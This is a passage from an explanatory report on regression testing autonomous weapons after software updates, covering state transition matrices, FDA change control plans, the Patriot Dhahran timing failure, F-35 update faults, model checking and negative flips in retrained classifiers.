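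The matrix in the design documents shows what the programmers intended, but for a re-test the team needs one that describes the software as built. A tool can often extract the transitions from hand-written code, or testers can put the gun into each state on a bench and send it every command and sensor signal. Logs from ordinary missions are weaker evidence because they can show that a transition happens but not that it never does.

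### An update that adds a state

The full cycle takes about eight seconds per drone, and a swarm flying at 30 metres per second covers 240 metres in that time. The developers therefore add an eighth state, "next target". After the gun destroys one drone, it picks another from the radar's list of detected objects. If the radar detected that drone within the last second, the gun fires at once; otherwise, it starts a countdown.

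The matrix now has 64 cells, 15 of them new. Eight of these describe which states can follow the new one, including itself, and seven describe how the gun can enter the new state from the others.

| New cells | Standby | Search | Track | Countdown | Fire | Hold fire | Fault | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From next target to | yes | yes | **NO** | yes | **yes** | yes | yes | yes |
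| To next target from | **NO** | **NO** | **NO** | **NO** | yes | **NO** | **NO** | (counted above) |

A program compares the two versions by lining up their matrices, confirming that the 49 old cells are the same, and listing the new ones. The "fire" column used to show one way to enter that state from another state, and now it shows two. The new transition, from "next target" to "fire", skips the countdown. This is easy to see in the printed table, but in a demonstration the gun would just appear to deal with swarms quickly.

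A carelessly written automatic check could still miss this problem. Suppose it tests whether every route from standby to fire goes through countdown. The updated gun passes, because it must count down and shoot at one drone before it can enter the next target state. A better check would test whether the gun can leave fire and return to it without a countdown in between, which only the updated version can do.

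The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator can still press stop while the gun is firing, but that is too late if the gun has opened fire on a friendly drone that the operator has never seen on the screen. The updated gun could therefore lose its exemption from senior review, as well as failing the re-test.

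Deleting the transition would restore the countdown but lose most of the speed. The developers could instead show the operator the next three targets while the gun is still shooting at the first, so the five-second countdowns overlap. That would be a new design, and testers would have to find out whether an operator can judge several targets at once.

### What the comparison misses

The developers could have written the same feature without adding a state. If the gun stayed in the fire state and swung its barrel to another drone, the two matrices would be identical, because the original already allows the gun to go from fire to fire. Cutting the countdown from five seconds to one would not change the matrix either, nor would retraining the classifier that works in the track state.

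One remedy is to define the states more finely. The directive allows this, since an operating state can be any variable or set of variables that reflects the weapon's status. The team could split "fire" into "firing at the announced target" and "firing at another target", and the hidden feature would then show up as a forbidden transition. But the table grows quickly. Adding one yes-or-no detail to every state, such as whether the console link works, turns seven states into 14 and 49 cells into 196. Ten such details would produce more than 51 million cells, too many to review by hand.

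It makes more sense to split only the states where a safety function depends on the difference. For the others, the team can write down what must be true when the gun enters the state, how long it may stay, and what it may do there. For countdown, they would write that the same target stays on the operator's screen, unchanged, for five full seconds. Testers then check these conditions after every update, even when the matrix has not changed.

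### Tracing the effects of a change

Change impact analysis means working out which safety functions an update could affect, including those its developers did not intend to change. The team needs a map showing which code implements each safety function, and the Department of Defense standard recommends making one. The team starts from every difference between the two versions and follows the connections until it reaches functions on the list of safety functions.

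Shared data is the easiest connection to follow. The new state takes its drones from the radar's list of detected objects, which previously only supplied the map on the console. The radar matches objects to their entries in the list by predicted position, so two drones that cross paths can swap labels. This is a minor nuisance on a map, but it could now make the gun swing from a hostile drone to a friendly one. The team therefore has to test the protection of friendly and civilian objects again, even though nobody has changed the classifier.

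Timing problems are harder to find. Sorting the list of drones takes up to 0.2 seconds and runs on the same processor that responds to the stop button. The gun used to stop within 0.15 seconds. If the stop command has to wait for the sorting to finish, the gun could take 0.35 seconds to stop, which exceeds the 0.3-second limit. The team would find this only by measuring the stop time with a long list, because a short one sorts almost instantly.

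Suppose the update also installs a new version of a shared component, the software library that keeps time. The countdown and the authorised period both depend on this library, so a small error in it could affect both. The release notes would probably mention the library in a single line.

The standard requires programmes to keep considering such changes after fielding and to make sure the people managing risk know about them. Its most specific instruction is an optional task under which the contractor reviews each proposed engineering change for new or altered hazards. The task also covers temporary changes, fault reports, and accidents involving similar systems. It binds the contractor only if the contract names it, so anyone judging a re-test should check the contract for it.

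### Choosing between a selective and a full re-test

Once the trace is complete, the team can repeat only the tests for the functions it identified, or repeat every test. The standard's guidance lists both limited and "100 percent" regression testing as options, but it gives no rule for choosing between them.

Suppose the gun has 400 tests. A computer can run 340 of them in simulation overnight, while the other 60 need live drones and about two hours each on a range, or 120 hours. If the trace shows that the change affects 12 of the live tests, a selective re-test needs only 24 hours on the range. Soldiers get the correction sooner, and the testers have time to examine the affected functions closely. They might press stop at fifty different moments instead of two.

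A selective re-test is only as good as the trace behind it. The team will not have chosen tests for the connections it overlooked, and those are the most likely to cause a surprise. A full re-test does not depend on anyone's understanding of the code. It also gives the new version its own complete set of results, so nobody has to piece together evidence from five earlier versions. But it costs much more, and it can give false comfort. All 400 tests predate next target, so the gun could pass every one and still skip the countdown.

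For most weapons, it makes sense to run every simulated test after every update, since repeating them costs little, and to be selective only with live tests. The team should add a few live tests picked at random from those the trace left out. If the weapon does worse on one of them, the trace was wrong, and a full re-test is the safest response. Running all the live tests is also worthwhile when an update changes the state transition matrix or a component that many functions share, because the effects are then hard to predict.

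A trace says least about a retrained model, because nobody can follow a changed parameter to the particular mistakes it will cause.

### Small changes that add up

Small increases in the error rate compound over successive updates. Suppose the team accepts any update that makes the gun at most 10 per cent more likely to select a friendly drone than the version before it. A difference that small may be hard to detect, but if eight updates in a row each use the full allowance, the error rate more than doubles (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

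Changes to different parts can add up too. One update shortens the countdown from five seconds to four, another improves the picture on the console but delays it by a second, and a third adds an "are you sure?" message that takes the operator a second to answer. Each may seem reasonable, but the operator now has two seconds to decide instead of five. The team would notice if its pass mark covered the operator's total time to decide, not just the countdown.

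The remedy is to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the original baseline, as with the scope of a senior approval. US rules for medical software recommend making both comparisons for changes that manufacturers plan in advance. Comparing a version with its predecessor is the quickest way to find which update caused a problem, and comparing it with the original shows how much the weapon has changed overall.

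This only works if the team can still run the original version, with its model, data, settings and suitable hardware. Old scores are not enough, because the tests change. If testers add 200 images of a new friendly drone, they need to run both versions on the new set. Otherwise, the updated gun may look worse only because the test got harder.

The original version can also become too low a standard. If the third update halves the error rate, later versions could lose all that gain and still match the original. The team should then raise the standard to the best version that has passed a full re-test, but it should not lower the standard after a bad update, because that would let the drift start again from a worse level.

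### Change plans agreed in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, since manufacturers want to keep retraining software after it has been approved. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The FDA issued a new edition in August 2025.

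The manufacturer describes a limited number of specific changes. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. If an update fails its pass marks and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it must not release the update.

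One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original device, within a margin set in advance. In one version, the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin. This is an improvement, but the plan did not include it, so the manufacturer has to apply again before selling the device for that purpose. In another example, the plan permits the change, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference from the one it promised, so it must also apply again.

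A plan for the gun could allow developers to retrain the classifier every month on images of new hostile drones. It would specify the types of target, the maximum error rate for friendly drones and how far the classifier could differ from the original version, and it would require the state transition matrix to stay the same. A retrained classifier that met these conditions could go into service without the new senior review that the gun might otherwise need. "Next target" would fall outside the plan. Both kinds of plan would still require testing, because medical manufacturers must test every update and section 3 would still apply to the gun.

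The FDA has drafted similar guidance for medical devices in general, not only those that use AI. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles on the approach for other agencies to follow.

### Where the medical comparison fails

An enemy can study a weapon and change tactics to defeat it, whereas a disease does not do this to a medical device. A test set that represented hostile drones well in January may be out of date by March, even though the pass marks still look sensible. A weapon's plan therefore needs an expiry date, and it should lapse early if the enemy starts using a countermeasure missing from the test set.

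Hospitals can also find out more easily whether their software was right. A doctor can check a scan again or follow the patient's recovery, and the FDA expects manufacturers to monitor devices in use. Gunfire may destroy the evidence of a mistake, and if a drone's wreckage falls in enemy territory, nobody may ever learn whose it was. An error rate can rise for months without anyone noticing, so the plan for a weapon has to require more proof before release.

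In most of the agency's examples, a clinician also acts on the software's output. The software recommends ventilator settings that a person then enters, or it moves an urgent X-ray up a radiologist's queue. An autonomous weapon acts on its own output. The agency treats changes that software makes automatically as more complex, and it considers the risk of each device before accepting a plan. By that reasoning, a plan for a weapon should allow fewer kinds of change than a plan for a device that only gives advice.

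The biggest difference may be who enforces the plan. The FDA is independent of the manufacturers, and it can go to court or have devices seized if a company departs from the agreed plan. It also recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of the planned changes and test methods. A military could hardly do that without helping its enemies, so a weapon's plan would stay secret. The service that wants the update could also be the one deciding whether it fits the plan. Someone outside the programme, such as the operational test office, would need to hold the test data and have the power to stop a release.

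## Re-testing conventional software

Conventional software, unlike a learned component, follows rules that a programmer wrote. In an autonomous weapon it does jobs such as keeping time, steering, checking the marked area and stopping an attack when the operator orders it. With the same inputs, timing and stored values, it does the same thing every time. Testers can therefore usually reproduce a fault they have found, and repeating an old test after an update gives a fair comparison with the previous version.

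### Four levels of testing

Engineers normally begin with the quickest tests and work up to the most realistic. A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself and compares its output with the correct answer. For the function that decides whether a point lies inside the marked area, testers would try points inside, outside and exactly on the boundary, as well as an area that crosses the 180° meridian, where longitude jumps from +180° to −180°. A computer can run thousands of these tests in minutes, and the programmer can see from a failure roughly which lines to check.

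Unit tests can't reveal a fault in how two pieces of code work together, and they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software still contained code written for the Ariane 4, and a number grew too large for the space the code reserved for it. Code that passed its tests in one weapon can fail in the same way when an update exposes it to new conditions.

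The next level is software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the full program runs on an ordinary computer while a second program simulates the weapon's surroundings. It finds faults that involve several parts of the program, such as a steering routine that is written for metres but receives feet. ArduPilot's *Simulation*, a user guide to an open-source drone autopilot, recommends this method for most users because it needs no vehicle hardware.

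Even a crude simulator can reveal many bugs. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), found that most of the ArduPilot bugs they examined appear under simple conditions that are easy to simulate. Of 33 bugs in the navigation software of an off-road robot, all but one would show up without a high-fidelity simulator. The exception involved mechanical vibration, which the simulator left out. But these bugs were all already known, and the share that a crude simulator can reveal may be lower among undiscovered ones.

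For hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers load the program onto the weapon's real computer and feed it simulated sensor signals. This reveals faults that tests on a desktop machine can miss, such as a processor that is too slow, a shortage of memory or less precise arithmetic. The results still depend on the quality of the simulated signals. When the US Army tested a new software release for Patriot, its air and missile defence system, in 2009 and 2010, it linked two of these simulators so that soldiers saw a combined picture from two batteries. But according to *Patriot/MEADS*, a chapter in the annual report of the operational test office (DOT&E), the Army had yet to act on advice to upgrade the simulators to model jamming and the equipment that tells friend from foe. These tests could therefore have missed a fault in how the new software handled either.

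Live trials test the whole weapon on a range against real targets and can reveal problems that no one thought to simulate. In one firing during the same Patriot tests, the system lost track of its target just after the first planned intercept. In another, a missile destroyed itself before reaching the target because of a problem with its fuze. But live trials are expensive, so there are few of them. The full operational test of a later Patriot release, build 8, included only five targets. Crews also often know roughly when a target will appear, and DOT&E's *PAC-3* recommended launching future targets unannounced.

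A re-test usually goes up these levels more than once. For build 8, the Army ran simulator missions from February to April 2017 and a live firing in June. It then ran regression tests in July and August, fired again in September, and held more regression tests and a final firing in October and November. The chapter does not explain why the regression tests were repeated, but a correction made during a test programme is also a change, so engineers who fix something after a live firing need to go back to the cheaper tests before they fire again.

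### Injected faults, timing and long runs

Three kinds of test deserve special attention after an update because ordinary missions seldom bring out the faults they find.

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the software responds. Testers can cut the link to the operator, freeze the reported position while the weapon keeps moving, send an impossible range of minus 40 metres or flip a single bit in memory. Many safety functions, including the response to lost communications, consist mainly of code that runs only when something goes wrong. In two widely used open-source drone autopilots, mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to software bugs.

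The timing of a failure matters as well as its type. Software may handle a lost link correctly during a search but not at the instant it switches from tracking to attacking. In simulation, testers can inject the same fault at thousands of different moments. They should then repeat a few cases on real hardware, because pulling out a cable may produce a burst of garbled messages where the simulated link simply went silent. Both kinds of test cover only the failures that testers have thought of.

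In timing tests, the slowest response matters more than the average. If a weapon obeys a stop order within 20 milliseconds 9,999 times and takes two seconds once, its average is still about 20 milliseconds. Testers therefore use the weapon's real computer and give it as many objects, messages and alarms as it could plausibly face, as with the long list of drones that slowed the example gun's stop button. Even then, they can't be sure they have seen the slowest possible response. On a simple processor, engineers can also calculate an upper limit from the code, but this is much harder on modern processors, where the time for one task depends on what else has been running.

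Long test runs reveal faults that build up over time. A program may fail to release memory it has finished with, fill its storage with log entries or let a tiny arithmetic error grow. A two-hour trial may not reveal any of these faults, and the best-known example in a weapon took about 100 hours to develop.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery was protecting the air base there but never engaged the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the software calculated time.

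When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next and searches only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the software treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the radar last detected it, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

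The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. But a binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The Patriot's computer had room for only 24 bits and dropped the rest. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second.

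In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second (100 × 3,600 × 10). Multiplying 3.6 million by 0.000000095 gives an error of about 0.34 seconds. GAO listed the effect on the range gate after different running times.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
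| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour the audit gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The battery at Dhahran would have missed the Scud at either speed, because it had been running for more than 100 hours. Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, and a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which would take about 20 hours.

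The rounding error does not fully explain the failure, however. As Skeel pointed out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the software calculates both times in the same slightly wrong way, the errors almost cancel when it subtracts one from the other. For two pulses one second apart, the calculated interval would be wrong by about a millionth of a second, in which time a Scud travels only about two millimetres.

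The errors stopped cancelling because of an earlier improvement. The software was about 20 years old, and programmers had modified it to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a subroutine, a reusable piece of code, that converted the clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. After 100 hours, the software could subtract a time from the old conversion, which was 0.34 seconds too low, from a nearly exact time from the new one. For pulses one second apart, it would calculate a gap of 1.34 seconds and look for the Scud too far along its path.

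On this account, the improvement made tracking after a long run worse than it would have been with the old conversion everywhere. The audit does not mention the incomplete change, and Skeel does not name a source for it. But the account fits the audit's figures and explains why the error did not cancel out.

The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February. It released a corrected version on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, switching the battery off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Officials had the data to work out the 20-hour limit but did not, because they assumed nobody ran a battery that long.

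With correct timing, the battery could have tracked the Scud and fired at it, though it might still have missed. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Patriots have also fired when they should not have, shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### The test that would have caught the fault

A unit test of the new subroutine would have passed, because the subroutine was accurate. The old conversion would probably have passed too, since it was wrong by only one part in a million. A short simulated attack would also have looked normal if the clock had started at zero.

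Testers needed a regression test that repeated the same simulated Scud attack at different clock readings. They could have set the clock to zero, eight, 24 and 100 hours and required the range gate to appear in the same place each time, because a missile's path does not depend on how long the radar has been on. If the test had allowed an error of up to ten metres, the software would have failed at eight hours, and at 100 hours the range gate would have been off by hundreds of metres. If the previous version had passed the same test, the testers would have known that the update caused the fault.

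Testers would not have needed to wait four days for the result if their equipment could set the clock forward. Tracing the change could have been even quicker, because a programmer who searched the code for every use of the old conversion would have had only about half a dozen places to check.

Setting the clock forward does not replace a real long run, because it won't fill the memory or the log. After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to check whether long operation caused other problems. The Army later included a "sustained operations" phase in its tests of Patriot builds 6, 7 and 8. *Patriot/MEADS CAP* dates the build 6 run to November 2006, and DOT&E lists one for build 7.

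However, the Army omitted this phase for build 6.5, which it tested in 2009 and 2010. DOT&E approved a reduced test plan because the software had changed less since build 6 than planners had expected. No public evidence shows that testers missed a long-run fault as a result. But the small size of a change is a poor reason to skip a long run, because the Dhahran fault came from a small subroutine missing from a few places. Build 6.5 also performed better than build 6 against some types of threat and worse against others, so its effects were not uniformly small.

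### What updates have done to the F-35

Dhahran was a single failure in very old software. The F-35 fighter has a longer and more recent record. It is a crewed aircraft, not an autonomous weapon, so its record is evidence only of how updates affect large military programs. Little comparable public evidence exists for autonomous weapons.

The operational test office (DOT&E) has reported the same problem for years. DOT&E's *JSF*, the F-35 chapter for the 2020 fiscal year, found that changes meant to add features or fix faults often made the software unstable or "adversely affected other functionality", and DOT&E had reported almost the same thing a year earlier. The developers were then trying to deliver a new version every six months. They later moved to a 12-month cycle, but DOT&E's *Assessment of Post-IOT&E F-35 Block 4 Operational Testing* (2024) found that the next version, 30R08, still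 introduced new faults in functions delivered earlier.

Testers halted operational testing of 30R08 in February 2024 because of severe faults and poor stability. Over the next few months they reported four more faults of the most severe grade, and many of the affected functions had worked in earlier versions, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of its latest annual report, covers the year to September 2025. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on software version 30R08, six of them in the most severe grade. Many again concerned functions that had worked before, which the office considers a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The developers had planned three iterations of this version and needed at least 13. They had meant to release it in March 2023 but had not done so by the end of September 2025, although the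 latest iteration was more stable.

These figures don't show how often an update breaks something, because the office does not publish how many functions testers checked. Tests are also meant to find faults before release. But repeating old tests is supposed to catch this kind of fault early, and here operational testers often found it after the developers had handed the software over.

Some of the causes would also apply to an autonomous weapon. In 2020, the developers tested the flight software and then combined it with mission data and other supporting products that had not been ready for those tests. The final package received "minimal, if any, testing" before it was fielded, and combat units found faults in one of the versions. A re-test therefore has to cover the exact combination that will go into service.

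The test equipment also lagged behind the software. The laboratory that prepares the F-35's threat data feeds simulated radar signals into the aircraft's electronics. In 2020, each of its test lines could produce only eight high-quality signals at a time, although the programme's own analysis had recommended 16 to 20. Threat data that worked in the laboratory could still have failed among the many radars of a real battlefield. The F-35's main combat simulator also needs updating for each software version. Officials did not expect to approve the 30R08 model for operational testing until early in fiscal year 2027, more than three years after the software's planned release. In the early 1990s, GAO had already listed inaccurate models and missing whole-system tests among the flaws in defence software testing.

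Because of these limits, the F-35 teams also use live weapons in regression tests. For version 30R06, four aircraft each dropped a guided bomb on a stationary target to check that the update had not disrupted the link between aircraft and weapon. All four drops succeeded. In earlier weapons trials, DOT&E found errors in the release range shown to the pilot.

### Proving that a forbidden state is out of reach

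Even a large set of tests tries only some of the orders in which events can happen. A model checker is a program that examines all of them, but in a simplified description of the software called a model. Starting from the initial state, it works out every state that could come next, whatever the sensors or operator do, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more. If it finds a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there. If it doesn't, it has proved that no sequence of steps in the model, however long, can reach one.

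For example, a loitering munition that needs the operator's approval for each target can be modelled with two variables. The first is whether the weapon is searching, tracking, attacking or returning to base. The second is whether it holds no approval, approval for the current target or approval for an earlier one. The weapon must not attack without approval or with approval for an earlier target, so two of the 12 combinations are forbidden.

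In the original version, the weapon returns to base if it loses its target. The checker finds that the weapon can reach only six of the 12 combinations, which include neither of the two forbidden ones. An update then lets the weapon search again after losing a target, and the checker prints a path to a forbidden combination.

| Event | What the weapon does next | Approval it holds |
|---|---|---|
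| The mission begins | Searches | None |
| The weapon finds vehicle A | Tracks A | None |
| The operator approves an attack on A | Tracks A | For A |
| A disappears behind a building | Searches | For A |
| The weapon finds vehicle B | Tracks B | For A |
| The software confirms that it holds an approval | Attacks B | For A |

The faulty instruction was already in the original version. It checks whether the weapon holds an approval but not which target the approval is for. That did no harm while the weapon could track only one target per mission, so every old test passed. Testers might miss the fault in the new version too, unless they happened to try a sequence in which the weapon receives an approval, loses the target and then detects a second vehicle.

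The developers could correct this by deleting the approval whenever the weapon loses its target. They would then run the checker again, because the earlier proof applied only to the earlier model. After every update, they should produce a new model from the new code and check it against the full list of forbidden states, including those that seem unrelated to the change. They should also review any edits to that list, because a programmer under pressure could make a failed proof succeed by redefining what is forbidden, without making the weapon any safer.

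A proof about the model applies to the weapon only if the model matches the software. An engineer who draws the model by hand may leave out the instruction that causes the fault, so it is safer to generate the model from the code. Even then, the proof usually assumes that the processor works correctly and that the program's calculations are exact. For example, a model of the Patriot that assumed a perfect clock could have passed every check while the real battery looked for the Scud in the wrong place.

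The proof also depends on the model's assumptions. In the munition's model, "vehicle A" is only a label. If the tracking software confuses A with B when they pass each other, the weapon could attack the wrong vehicle without entering a forbidden state. This kind of proof also cannot establish that vehicle A is a tank, because that depends on a learned component, and proofs about neural networks are much more limited.

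The main practical obstacle is the number of combinations, as it was with the gun's state transition matrix. A clock that counts to 3.6 million could alone multiply that number by 3.6 million. Modern checkers can group many combinations and examine them together, and engineers can leave out details that don't affect the forbidden states. Some checkers look only at sequences up to a set length, such as 50 steps, which is good for finding faults quickly but doesn't rule out a failure at step 51. If the checker runs out of time or memory, the team has no proof and should not record the result as a pass.

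## Re-testing a retrained model

The example gun's classifier, a learned component, distinguishes hostile drones from other aircraft. If it mistakes a helicopter for a hostile drone, the gun can fire on the helicopter, even with a proof that it always counts down first. When developers retrain the classifier, testers have no changed lines of code to trace, so they run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and compare the outputs. If they compare only the averages, they can miss a serious loss of safety.

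### When the average improves but safety gets worse

Suppose the testers have 10,000 recorded scenes and know what each one shows. The old version is right in 9,500 and the new version in 9,600, so accuracy has risen from 95 to 96 per cent. The new version fixed 300 of the old version's errors but got 200 scenes wrong that the old version had got right.

Each of those 200 scenes is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is their share of all the scenes, here 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2 per cent. The change in accuracy is only the difference between the fixes (3 per cent) and the negative flips (2 per cent), so an update that fixed 100 errors and introduced no new ones would also have raised accuracy by one point.

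*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) draws this distinction for software that detects malicious phone apps, whose makers also keep changing their methods. It uses "forgetting" for the net loss, and by that measure the gun's classifier has forgotten nothing. The paper illustrates the difference with two updates that have the same forgetting, although one has negative flips in 1 case out of 10 and the other in 3 out of 10.

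Some of the flips fall in scenes where a mistake would be serious. In the 1,000 scenes that show civil aircraft, the new version fixed 5 errors and made 30 new ones, raising the total from 10 to 35.

| Result | All scenes | Scenes with civil aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 9,300 | 960 |
| Old version wrong, new version right | 300 | 5 |
| Old version right, new version wrong | 200 | 30 |
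| Both versions wrong | 200 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, which the American psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, shows whether luck could explain such a difference. It ignores the scenes that both versions got right or both got wrong, because those don't favour either version. If the versions were equally good, each remaining scene would be as likely to be a fix as a new error. The test squares the difference between the number of fixes and the number of new errors, then divides by their sum. A result above 3.84 would occur by luck less than 5 per cent of the time.

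- For all scenes, (300 − 200)² ÷ (300 + 200) = 20, in favour of the new version.
- For civil aircraft, (30 − 5)² ÷ (30 + 5) ≈ 17.9, in favour of the old version.

If the two versions were equally good, results this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 comparisons. So the new version is better overall but worse with civil aircraft. The two results differ because only 35 of the 500 changed scenes involve civil aircraft. In the other 9,000 scenes, the new version fixed 295 errors and introduced 170 new ones, a net gain that outweighs the losses with civil aircraft.

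The average, and therefore the verdict on the new version, also depends on the mix of scenes in the recordings the testers choose. If civil aircraft had appeared in more than about 36 per cent of the scenes, the new version would have had the lower average, even with the same error rates.

One wrong label does not necessarily make the gun select an aircraft, because the software can examine many images before it starts a countdown. But to pass its test, the gun must not select any civilian aircraft, so an update that more than triples these labelling errors should not go into service just because its average performance is good.

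McNemar's test treats each scene as separate evidence, so if all 30 new errors came from one video of one helicopter, the result would greatly overstate the evidence. Testers should count flights instead of frames. The formula is also an approximation that can mislead when few results change. Five new errors and no fixes give a result of 5, which is above the 3.84 threshold, but by an exact coin-toss calculation, luck alone would produce a split that uneven about 6 per cent of the time. For rare objects such as air ambulances, someone should examine every negative flip, whatever the test result.

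### Why retraining breaks what worked

Some flips are due to chance. Training usually starts from random parameter values and presents the data in random order, so two runs can end with models that make different mistakes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), whose definition of the negative flip rate is used here, compared two copies of ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random starting values. Each copy was right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but on 10.4 per cent one copy was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause new errors on about 5.2 per cent of all the images, with no gain in overall accuracy.

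Testers can find out how much chance contributes to the errors by asking the developers to repeat the training several times. If every run produces new errors on the same helicopters, the training data are probably the cause. If the errors differ from run to run, adding a few helicopter images may not fix them.

Changes in the training data are another cause. Suppose the old training set had 20,000 images, of which 2,000 showed civil aircraft. Developers add 30,000 images of a new hostile drone, so the share of civil aircraft falls from 10 to 4 per cent. In doubtful cases, the retrained model will tend to favour "drone", because that answer was right more often during training. Mislabelled images can cause similar errors, especially if they all come from one batch.

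Adding new categories can also make a classifier worse at recognising the old ones. A classifier scores each category and picks the highest, and the margin is the right category's lead over its closest rival. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that adding categories shrinks these margins, so a small shift in the scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A gun retrained to recognise five new drones could therefore become worse at recognising helicopters.

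Catastrophic forgetting can affect retrained models as well as models that learn in service. If developers continue training the old model only on images of the new drone, nothing penalises it for losing its ability to recognise helicopters. Yan and colleagues found negative flips even when they started training from the old model's parameters. Mixing old images into the new training set helps, if the developers have kept them.

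Finally, retraining can shift the confidence scores. Suppose the gun treats an object as a hostile drone when the score for that label reaches 0.9. The old version gave a certain helicopter 0.85, but the new version gives it 0.92, so the gun now treats it as a target. This can happen even if the new version still ranks real drones above helicopters, because all its scores may be a little higher. Developers can correct this by raising the threshold, but testers should then repeat the comparison with the exact threshold that will go into service. They should also score the gun's decision to accept a target, since comparing only the most likely labels could miss the problem.

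An update can also make the model easier to fool without changing its answers on ordinary images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this loss a robustness negative flip.

### How often updates cause negative flips

Recent studies have found negative flips in language models as well as image classifiers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, which used 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, they reported that Qwen3 got wrong 29.3 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. As a share of all the questions, this flip rate is 12.2 per cent. The two ways of calculating the rate give similar results for the gun, whose old classifier was right in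 95 per cent of scenes, but very different results when the old model is weak.

The table gives results from three studies as a share of all test cases. None of these updates used a special method to prevent flips. Where developers added categories, the figures cover only images from the original categories.

| Update | Study | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
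| Same image classifier, trained again | Yan and colleagues | −0.1 | 6.4% |
| Image classifier, twice as many images per category | Yan and colleagues | +4.9 | 4.0% |
| Image classifier, 500 categories increased to 1,000 | Yan and colleagues | −4.4 | 8.1% |
| Image classifier, new categories (CIFAR-100 images) | Ricci and colleagues | −7.1 | 14.0% |
| Language model, Llama 3 to 3.1 | Sheng and Lu | −0.6 | 9.2% |
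| Language model, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Sheng and Lu | +2.1 | 12.2% |
| Language model, Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Sheng and Lu | +14.2 | 7.2% |

Even the Gemma update, which raised accuracy by 14 points, broke about one answer in 14. These rates don't apply to a gun, because a model that recognises a handful of objects should make far fewer errors than one that answers exam questions. But every update caused some flips, including those that brought large improvements.

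Some apparent flips are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each model the same 2,000 questions ten times. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but it became reliably worse on 10.3 per cent of the questions and less accurate in physics. Qwen3 gained 2.8 points overall but became less accurate in law. The evidence that Qwen3 got worse on particular questions is weaker, because randomly shuffling the version labels could have produced as many apparent declines.

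For the Llama update, a single run missed 42 per cent of the questions on which performance had really changed, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise. An image classifier usually gives the same answer to the same image, so testers would learn nothing by repeating the image. They can get a benefit similar to that of repeated runs by using many frames of the same aircraft and comparing how often each version is right.

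The software around a model can also affect the flip rate. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a search result is relevant. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 Mini misjudged 28.0 per cent of the results that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly, and with another set it misjudged 11.5 per cent. For the gun, the equivalent would be a change in how the software crops or brightens an image before the classifier receives it, which is another reason to test a retrained model inside the weapon.

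### Reducing flips during training

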